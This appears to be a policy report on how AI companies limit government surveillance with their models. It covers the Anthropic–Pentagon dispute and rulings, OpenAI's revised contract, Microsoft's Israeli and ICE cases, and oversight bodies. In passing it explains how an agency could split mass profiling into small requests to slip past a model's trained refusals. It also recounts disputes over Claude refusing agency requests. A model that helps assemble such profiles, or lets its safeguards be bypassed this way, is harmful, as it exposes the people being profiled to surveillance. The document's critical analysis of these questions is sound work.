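Clio protects users from employees reading their chats more than from data collection, since Anthropic still has to store the chats and have a model process them. Its privacy checks can also fail, for example by letting through a summary that mentions the only vet on a small island, which identifies her without giving her name.

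The minimum group size is the main limit on Clio's usefulness for public safety, though, because it hides unusual attackers along with other unusual users. Anthropic might learn from Clio that several hundred people were role-playing school shootings, which would be a good reason to change how Claude responds. But someone would still have to read the chats to find the one person who intended to carry one out.

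## What do companies promise about government surveillance, and have they held to it?

A government that wants to watch people can demand a company's records, but it can also buy the company's AI model and run it on records the government already has. Most large AI companies have rules that restrict using their models for surveillance. In 2026 the United States government asked its suppliers to allow any lawful use instead. Anthropic refused and lost its military business, while OpenAI signed and then rewrote its terms within days.

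### The clauses

| Company | What it says about surveillance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Forbids "mass surveillance, including mass domestic surveillance" | Anthropic can tailor its rules for a government customer |
| OpenAI | Says its models should never facilitate mass surveillance; national security uses need its approval | Outsiders can't see what it approves |
| Google | Forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent | Google can make exceptions for public benefit |
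| Microsoft | "We do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians" | Microsoft decides what counts as mass surveillance |
| Amazon | Forbids "unlawful tracking, monitoring, and identification" | Lawful tracking is allowed |
| Meta (Llama) | Forbids processing sensitive personal data without the rights and consents the law requires | The law may require none, and Meta can't see how people use downloaded models |
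| xAI (now SpaceXSI) | Forbids stalking and publishing private details | The rule is aimed at individuals more than states |

Amazon's and Meta's clauses prohibit little that the law doesn't already. Google's is the strictest if read literally, because it requires consent and hardly anyone consents to surveillance. But that reading would forbid police who have a warrant from tracking a kidnapper, so Google has to rely on exceptions. None of the companies says how many people a customer can watch before the surveillance becomes "mass".

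Google's promise on surveillance used to be firmer. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on software that analysed military drone footage, it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google removed the whole list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the replacement principles, Google promises human oversight and due diligence in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

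The old pledge was vague because countries disagree about which surveillance norms they accept, but it did commit Google to turning down some work. Under the new wording, Google can take on almost any surveillance project if the company decides it has been careful enough.

### The Pentagon asks for "any lawful use"

Anthropic was an early and willing military supplier. It says it was the first frontier AI company to put models on the US government's classified networks, and that it has supported American forces since June 2024. It signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Federal customers may use Claude only in compliance with Anthropic's usage policy, under terms published by the reseller Carahsoft.

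On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic offered to allow any lawful use of Claude except mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

In a public statement for Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei gave different reasons for the company's limits on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He considered today's models too unreliable for such weapons, a problem that better models might solve. He objected to mass surveillance because he thought it would undermine democracy, and a more reliable model would make that worse.

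### How surveillance can be lawful and still be mass surveillance

Amodei argued that the law has not kept up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and an agency used to need many analysts to combine them. A powerful model can automatically assemble them into a detailed picture of the life of every person in a population.

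Suppose a military intelligence office buys a year of phone-location records from weather and shopping apps, covering a million people in one American city. The records identify each phone by a number instead of its owner's name. The office asks a model to work out where each phone is at night, match the addresses to property records, and list everyone who attended a particular mosque or a protest in June.

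The office's lawyers might well approve this. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company, but government lawyers have argued that the ruling doesn't cover data anyone can buy. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that its analysts had searched purchased location data on Americans without a warrant. They did so in five investigations over two and a half years, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026).

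A contract for "any lawful use" would therefore probably let the office run its search, while a ban on mass domestic surveillance would forbid it. Conversely, if an agency illegally tapped one journalist's phone and had a model transcribe the calls, it would break the "lawful" clause but not the ban, because surveillance of one person isn't mass surveillance.

A model also makes such a search far cheaper. If an analyst needed one working day to build each profile, a million profiles would take about 4,500 analysts a full year. At a hypothetical $2 per profile, the office would pay $2 million for a model to build them.

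The weakness in Anthropic's ban is its wording. Lawfare, a site about national security law, points out that "mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law and doesn't match any legal category. If the office searched the same records for 300 people who had visited an extremist's house, Anthropic and the Pentagon could reasonably disagree about whether the ban applied. The office would want only 300 people, but the model would have to examine the records of a million to find them.

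### The refusal and the blacklisting

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until the evening of 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon threatened to cancel the contract and to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to put national defence first. Amodei refused on 26 February. He noted that the last two threats contradicted each other, since they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

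The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to make the Pentagon obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. Semafor notes that the label is usually reserved for companies from unfriendly countries, such as China's Huawei. It lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its own systems and its contractors' work. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so a company that made jet engines for the air force could still use Claude to write its advertisements.

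The Pentagon had used Claude in an operation in Venezuela, and it kept using the model in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). If officials had seriously feared sabotage, they would probably have tried harder to keep Claude out of a war, although replacing software built into military systems takes time.

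### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that the law, rather than a company, should set the limits on surveillance. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress makes the law, and judges enforce it, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If they can forbid what the law allows, a private company is setting national policy. Another supplier might refuse to let its model support Taiwan's defence or any operation ordered by a president it disliked. Many people who welcome Anthropic's limits would object to those refusals.

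Amodei accepts part of this. His statement says that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The Pentagon also argued that the limits were unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But Lawfare presumes that the Pentagon already has uses for data that Anthropic's policy would forbid. And if the department had no interest in mass surveillance, it would have lost very little by agreeing to the ban.

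Its practical argument is more persuasive. A commander can't stop mid-operation to ask a supplier whether its terms allow a request, and soldiers could die if a model refused to help. According to the Washington Post, officials had asked Amodei what would happen if a nuclear missile were flying towards the United States, and understood him to say that they could call Anthropic to work it out. Anthropic called this account false.

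According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence before the courts included refusals by Claude when researchers at one agency put questions to it, and a statement by Anthropic that a possible Pentagon operation would breach its terms. The latter is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

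In November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described much wider restrictions, saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". Anthropic's standard usage policy does restrict weapons work, but Amodei had presented the dispute as being over only two exceptions. The gap between these accounts supports the Pentagon's complaint that a supplier's terms can be hard to work with.

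These arguments justify buying from someone else, but they are a much weaker defence of the supply chain designation, because a customer that dislikes a seller's terms can decline the contract. The argument from democracy also has a gap on purchased data, because the practice of buying it rests more on elected lawmakers' failure to decide than on a decision they made. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying Americans' data to avoid getting a warrant, but the Senate never voted on it.

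### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology asked to file a brief in the Washington case. The ACLU (2026) cited the two groups' long record of litigation over mass domestic surveillance.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
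|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| Law | A defence procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No; it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
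| Effect | The court permanently blocked the designation | The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had acted out of "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. In Washington, the majority upheld Anthropic's exclusion without saying that the company was hostile. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the judges thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company couldn't reach the model after delivering it. They also excused the Pentagon's failure to follow a required procedure as a harmless error. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent.

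The Washington ruling concerns the government's power to exclude a supplier and doesn't settle whether the Pentagon may lawfully profile Americans from purchased records. But its reasoning could discourage companies from setting limits on surveillance, because the court treated a model's trained refusals as a possible security risk. Anthropic trains such refusals into Claude through its constitution, which teaches the model not to help with repression.

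On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

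### What the refusal cost

In March, Anthropic's chief financial officer told the court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Anthropic was more cautious in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. It told investors that holding its position had cost it revenue and that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions", according to Freedom Bunker and Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

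The direct loss is small, since contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. The company is more worried about other customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

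Investors nevertheless valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November. Its stand was costly, and in February it didn't know how costly, which is good evidence that it meant what it said. But it could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, while a start-up that made half its sales to the military would probably have had to sign.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the Pentagon had accepted limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Excerpts OpenAI published the next day showed that the Pentagon could use its models for "all lawful purposes". In intelligence work, the Pentagon had to follow the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, the main surveillance statutes and an executive order on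 intelligence. It also could not use the models for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

Critics quickly pointed out that this mostly restated the law. The agency in the example above could call its search of location data constrained, because its lawyers had approved the search and the agency had a list of approved purposes. Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt argued that the deal did allow domestic surveillance. He noted that the executive order cited in the deal lets agencies collect communications outside the United States, which can include Americans' messages.

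OpenAI argued that its agreement was at least as protective as Anthropic's because it relied on more than the contract's wording. The company would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems, and involve staff with security clearances. It could also end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. OpenAI said that naming the current laws in the contract would preserve today's standards even if the government later weakened those laws.

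On 2 March Altman said OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the deal and conceded it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The revised text says the Pentagon shall not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". It specifically rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services unless the contract was changed again.

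The new wording is a substantial improvement because it deals directly with purchased data, the subject of Amodei's argument. Under it, the search for people who had attended the mosque would almost certainly be a breach if those people were American.

The clause may not protect foreign students or undocumented workers in the United States, because American surveillance law defines a "U.S. person" as roughly a citizen or permanent resident. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave room for an agency to collect Americans' data while looking for someone else. And the restriction still begins by referring to applicable law, which the government could cite to read the rest narrowly.

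Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned on 7 March. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She said her concern was about governance, because OpenAI had announced the deal before defining the safeguards. The revision supports her point, since OpenAI found better wording in three days and could presumably have asked for it before signing.

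Other companies also accepted the government's standard. News outlets reported in February that xAI had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. In April, The Information reported a Google agreement allowing use for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement says the system is "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. The phrase "not intended for" describes an expectation and would be hard for a company to enforce.

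The Pentagon therefore had other models to choose from, and Anthropic's refusal did not by itself protect anyone from surveillance. It may have helped indirectly. OpenAI revised its contract while the public was comparing the two companies, and might not have mentioned purchased data if Amodei hadn't drawn attention to the issue.

### Microsoft and the Israeli phone calls

In August 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was storing recordings of ordinary Palestinians' phone calls in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Sources described the system's intended scale as "a million calls an hour", and some said that officers had used the recordings to choose targets for air strikes.

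Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military that May and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report it ordered a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including the military's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled the unit's access to those services. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work.

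Microsoft kept its promise in this case, and it acted against a state customer, which few technology companies have done publicly. But it acted only after journalists had investigated. The Guardian also reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, before Microsoft cut the unit off. The unit therefore probably still had the recordings.

### US immigration enforcement on Azure

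The same promise led to a different result in the United States. In February 2026 the Guardian reported, citing leaked documents, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had more than tripled the data it kept on Azure in six months, from about 400 terabytes to almost 1,400. ICE was greatly expanding its arrests and deportations at the time. The documents did not show what the data contained, so it could have included surveillance footage, detention records or ordinary office files.

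Microsoft replied that its terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that it did not believe ICE was engaged in this. It may be right, but it had also found no problem in its first review of the Israeli contracts. It has not published comparable findings about ICE, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same test to both customers. It has more to lose from a dispute with the US government, as Anthropic's experience shows.

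### Anthropic's intelligence work

Anthropic sells to intelligence agencies, so its promise is narrower than it might sound. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis company, to supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. In June 2025 it introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. These models refuse less often when they handle classified material. Anthropic's founders told investors that the company works with the US and allied governments in areas including "intelligence collection".

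None of this necessarily breaks the promise. Amodei's statement supports lawful foreign intelligence, and the limit he defended against the Pentagon concerned domestic surveillance. Anthropic also seems to have applied that limit before the dispute began. In September 2025 Semafor reported that the company had turned down contractors who wanted to use Claude for surveillance work with federal law enforcement agencies, which annoyed the White House.

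The distinction between foreign and domestic surveillance protects Americans less than it seems to. When an American agency intercepts the messages of a businessman in Istanbul, it also gets the messages that his sister in Chicago sends him, and a model that summarises the collection will read both. Amodei's two exceptions give the businessman very little protection, even if he has done nothing wrong and the agency is collecting messages from millions of people like him. The usage policy that Anthropic describes in its prospectus forbids mass surveillance in general, which ought to cover him, but Anthropic can adjust that policy for a government customer.

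Palantir makes it harder to know how customers use Claude. If Palantir builds Claude into a larger product, a government agency's staff may never deal with Anthropic. Anthropic then depends on Palantir to pass on the limits on Claude's use and report any breach. Palantir also sells software to ICE, including a system for tracking people through the deportation process.

### Who can see what the customer does?

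An AI company can usually examine an ordinary customer's requests. It has far less access to a classified system, which only people with security clearances can enter. In the Washington case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivering it. This helped Anthropic in court, but a company that can't access its model can hardly monitor how officers use it. It has to rely on the contract, what the customer tells it, and the refusals it has trained into the model.

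Those refusals are a weak safeguard against mass profiling, because an agency can split the work into many small requests. OpenAI's cleared employees might notice the pattern if they can see enough of the traffic. OpenAI hasn't said how much they can see, or what they may tell colleagues without clearances. An employee who found a serious breach might break the law by describing it publicly.

Ordinary cloud services have a similar problem for a different reason. Microsoft doesn't read its customers' stored files, because a hospital or a bank wouldn't use a provider that did. For the Israeli review, it used its own business records, such as accounts and internal emails. These were enough to detect heavy use of storage in the Netherlands, but Microsoft had to know where to look.

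Companies could make more use of this kind of evidence. If a police ministry suddenly bought enough computing power to process 40 million short requests, its supplier would see the increase on the bill without reading any of the requests. The supplier could then ask what the work was for and suspend the service if the answer was unsatisfactory. That check wouldn't identify every abuse, and a ministry could hide its purpose by spreading the work across several suppliers.

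Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, and congressional intelligence committees can see more than the companies because they can examine classified programmes. The public learned about the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases because a senator asked and the agency answered. A contract could require an agency to give one of these overseers the model's usage records, so that someone with the right clearance could check the promise without giving the supplier a veto over operations.

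## Who can hold a company to its commitments?

A company's commitment is more reliable if someone other than the executives who made it can enforce it. Inside the large AI companies, the bodies with the strongest formal powers mostly deal with catastrophic risks, and few have a clear mandate over surveillance, privacy or discrimination. Regulators and courts, by contrast, have had privacy and discrimination laws for decades but have very little law on dangerous models.

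| Body | What can it stop? | Does its mandate include social harms and civil liberties? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The development or release of a model | Not under the scaling policy |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Very little directly, but it elects most of the board | Its mission is broad; its powers over Risk Reports concern catastrophic risk |
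| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Nothing; it makes recommendations | Hardly, since it applies the Preparedness Framework |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Any release | OpenAI hasn't said |
| Google DeepMind's review councils | Google's framework doesn't specify | One council has a broad mandate |
| Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | It can restrict sensitive projects or refer them to senior leaders | Yes |
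| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta's decisions on particular posts and accounts | Yes, but only for content on Meta's platforms |

### Two employees with something to report

Suppose one Anthropic employee finds that colleagues skipped a test for biological weapons and hid the fact. Another finds that managers knowingly let a police force violate the usage policy by using Claude to track protesters.

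The first employee can report the breach anonymously under Anthropic's scaling policy. The company gives staff a choice of recipients, including an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to update the board every quarter on all such reports, including those it finds baseless. It must promptly notify the board of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

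The second employee has less to rely on. Anthropic (2026) lists three channels for staff on its transparency page: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety concerns, and the anonymous channel, which is specifically for breaches of the scaling policy. It promises confidentiality and protection from retaliation. The emergency system might well deal with the police force, but Anthropic has published no comparable promise to investigate its managers or tell the board about them.

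AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, noted that an earlier version of Anthropic's reporting policy was not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic dealt with other misconduct under policies it had not yet made public. Those policies may be good, but outsiders can't check them. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said he was looking for a commitment to publish how often staff use the channels and how the company handles their reports.

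The law also treats the two employees differently. California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the statute. A more general California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is illegal. The second employee would therefore have much less protection if tracking the protesters broke Anthropic's own rules but not the law.

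Microsoft has come closest to an equivalent for social harms. In November 2025, after the revelations about Israel's Unit 8200, it told employees they could use its misconduct portal to anonymously raise concerns about how the company develops and deploys its technology.

### Sign-off and outside review at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a Risk Report is adequate and a model can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Trust, which must approve the report only if the company's case relies heavily on the risk from competitors' models. GovAI suggested requiring the board to approve every model above a certain capability level, which would add little burden for Anthropic.

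In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer, according to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). Without such a request, Anthropic must get a review only if a model has reached the automated-research threshold and the public report omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important.

The reviewer gets a nearly complete copy and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, or be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. These rules are strict. METR's doubts about the automated-research threshold also show that a reviewer can publicly question an important judgement.

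But Anthropic also requires reviewers to have significant experience testing for dangerous capabilities. A civil-liberties lawyer wouldn't qualify, and would find little to review in a report on weapons, sabotage and automated research. The policy lists privacy as a reason to redact a report.

About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Anthropic's own review of the policy's first year found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

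### The Trust's power over the board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form leaves directors answerable only to shareholders, so the company created a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors but can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* In principle, they could replace directors who had approved a contract for mass surveillance.

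Their majority is less secure than it looks. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three directors directly and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but needs the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

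Anthropic's seven founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on shareholder proposals, so no proposal can pass if they oppose it. Investors at other companies have used such proposals to press for human rights reviews.

### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, but the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. The California Attorney General (2025) obtained an agreement to this effect when OpenAI restructured. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. On safety and security issues, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' profits.

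The committee could therefore stop a product because of a harm that no framework lists. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, committee chair Zico Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance. The reasons for the delays are not public.

OpenAI hasn't explained what it counts as "safety and security". If the term includes civil liberties, the committee should have examined the Pentagon contract that OpenAI signed in February and rewrote within days. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether it did. The California agreement commits OpenAI to reducing risks to "teens and others" but doesn't mention privacy, discrimination or surveillance.

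The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. Most of the people who oversee the business for the Foundation also sit on the business's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement for at least two directors who serve only the nonprofit. OpenAI met this requirement in September 2026 by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the second such director out of 11, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of the company.

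The power to halt releases also had limited use in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved. In June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they didn't need to stop it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about it.

California makes it harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee quietly. The company must give the state's Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes. But the notice requirement does not let the Attorney General veto a change.

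Formal powers can also fail under pressure. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to a campaign by Microsoft, other investors and employees who held valuable shares. Staff can hold a company to its principles, as Google employees did over military drones in 2018, but they can also have a financial reason to side with management.

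### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google DeepMind says its Responsibility and Safety Council checks projects against Google's AI principles, and its AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from very powerful future systems. The first council has the broader mandate, but Google removed the explicit pledge on surveillance from those principles in 2025. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a paper by a GovAI researcher, points out that the framework doesn't identify who can block a release or what happens if internal teams disagree. Google will involve outside experts "as needed" but doesn't define when they are needed.

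Microsoft's internal process is the clearest exception to the focus on catastrophe. Staff must refer a project for a "sensitive uses" review if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, injure them, or threaten their human rights. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to supply facial recognition to a California police force that wanted to scan everyone its officers stopped, because he expected the system to misidentify women and members of minorities too often. But a review of a proposed sale can't reveal what a customer does later, and Microsoft learned about Unit 8200's phone recordings from journalists.

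Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company that created it, which is rare. It judges Meta's decisions on particular posts against the company's rules and international human rights standards, and Meta must carry out its rulings unless doing so would break the law. In 2024, it ruled that Meta had been wrong to leave up an AI-generated nude image resembling an Indian public figure. Its broader recommendations aren't binding, and its authority is limited to content, so it can't decide whether Meta releases a model or lets the Muse agent keep files on its users' friends.

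### Human rights impact assessments

A human rights impact assessment examines how a product or contract could affect people's rights, and usually includes interviews with those at risk. Companies have published only a few about AI, and the results vary widely.

In 2019, Google commissioned the consultancy BSR to assess software that recognises celebrities in video. It then offered the tool only to approved media customers, limited the people it could recognise and let celebrities opt out. The assessment worked well because it came before the launch, when the changes were still easy to make.

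Meta asked BSR to examine its conduct during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content, and that it had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Meta then built a Hebrew classifier, which was a useful correction but came after people had lost posts and accounts during a war.

In 2023, after shareholders pressed for one, Microsoft published an assessment of its cloud and AI sales to US police and immigration agencies. The law firm that wrote it recommended closer checks on customers. Microsoft continued to serve Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

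Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a human rights impact assessment of its models. But Anthropic requires its suppliers to meet labour and human rights standards, so it has already accepted that a company should be accountable on these issues.

### Auditors and attorneys general

OpenAI has invited outside assessors to work on site and has set rules on conflicts of interest and on how to resolve disputes. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These assessors get much closer access than most auditors, but the subjects they examine are technical. The evaluators that signers of the White House accord must find by the end of December are likely to examine technical subjects too.

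Anthropic also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard requires companies to assess effects on individuals and society, but an auditor mainly checks that a company has a process for doing so. A certified company could still decide that a harmful effect was acceptable.

State attorneys general have a broader mandate than any of these reviewers, since they can usually enforce consumer protection and privacy law as well as safety rules. In August, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face break-in and accused OpenAI of "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe. Attorneys general can also obtain large sums. Meta agreed that month to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised the issue for years, according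 to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

### What privacy cases have achieved

| Case | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook users in Illinois, over facial recognition (2021) | $650 million settlement | More than a million people received roughly $400 each |
| Texas against Meta, over facial recognition (2024) | $1.4 billion settlement | Meta had already shut the system down in 2021 |
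| Dutch data protection authority against Clearview AI, over a database of faces (2024) | €30.5 million fine | Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the decision unenforceable |
| Italian data protection authority against OpenAI (2024) | €15 million fine | A court in Rome reportedly annulled it in 2026 |

The Texas settlement is 1,400 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. A company can therefore lose far more money for breaking a privacy law than for breaking its own framework for catastrophic risk, even though companies give these frameworks far more attention internally.

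The Italian regulator got more from a quick order than from the fine. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI added an age check for Italian users, clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

The authority issued the fine in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a proper legal basis, had failed to notify it of a data breach, and had no adequate way to keep out young children. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate and saying it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy in the period concerned. A court suspended the fine in March 2025 and, according to press reports, annulled it a year later.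 OpenAI could afford to contest the fine for years, but it could not have waited that long to get back into the Italian market.

### What can an injured person do?

A person affected by a company's own privacy failure has several options, at least in Europe. If an assistant sends a tenant's medical history to her landlord, she can complain to a data protection authority and sue for compensation, though she must show that the breach harmed her. In the United States, her rights vary by state, and the company's terms may require private arbitration. Illinois residents have unusually strong rights because the state's biometric law lets each person claim fixed damages.

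A successful lawsuit doesn't guarantee payment. Clearview collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold face searches to the police. It couldn't afford a conventional payout, so in 2025 a US judge approved a settlement that gave the people in its database a 23% stake in the company. The stake was then worth about $52 million, but they get money only if the company is sold, goes public or buys out their share.

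A person is in a much worse position when a government uses a company's model to watch her. She probably doesn't know about the surveillance, and a court may require proof of it. In 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages. She usually can't enforce the AI company's usage policy either.

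Customers can at least appeal a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025, or about one appeal for every 20 bans. People harmed by those customers have no comparable procedure, although the UN's Guiding Principles call for companies to offer or join one. Adding such a procedure to a usage policy would be sensible.

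Relatives of someone who has died are the most likely to get a hearing, as the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits show. They know that harm occurred, can point to a particular chatbot and can seek large damages. If ten million people stopped attending political meetings because they suspected surveillance, they would also suffer a serious loss, but few could prove it in court.

### The companies' case for discretion

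Companies argue that they need discretion because the technology changes faster than rules can and courts may take years to act. Rigid rules can also discourage honesty. Under Anthropic's old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to admit it. GovAI eventually came to a fairly positive view of the rewritten policy, partly because it preferred openness about the limits to a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't keep.

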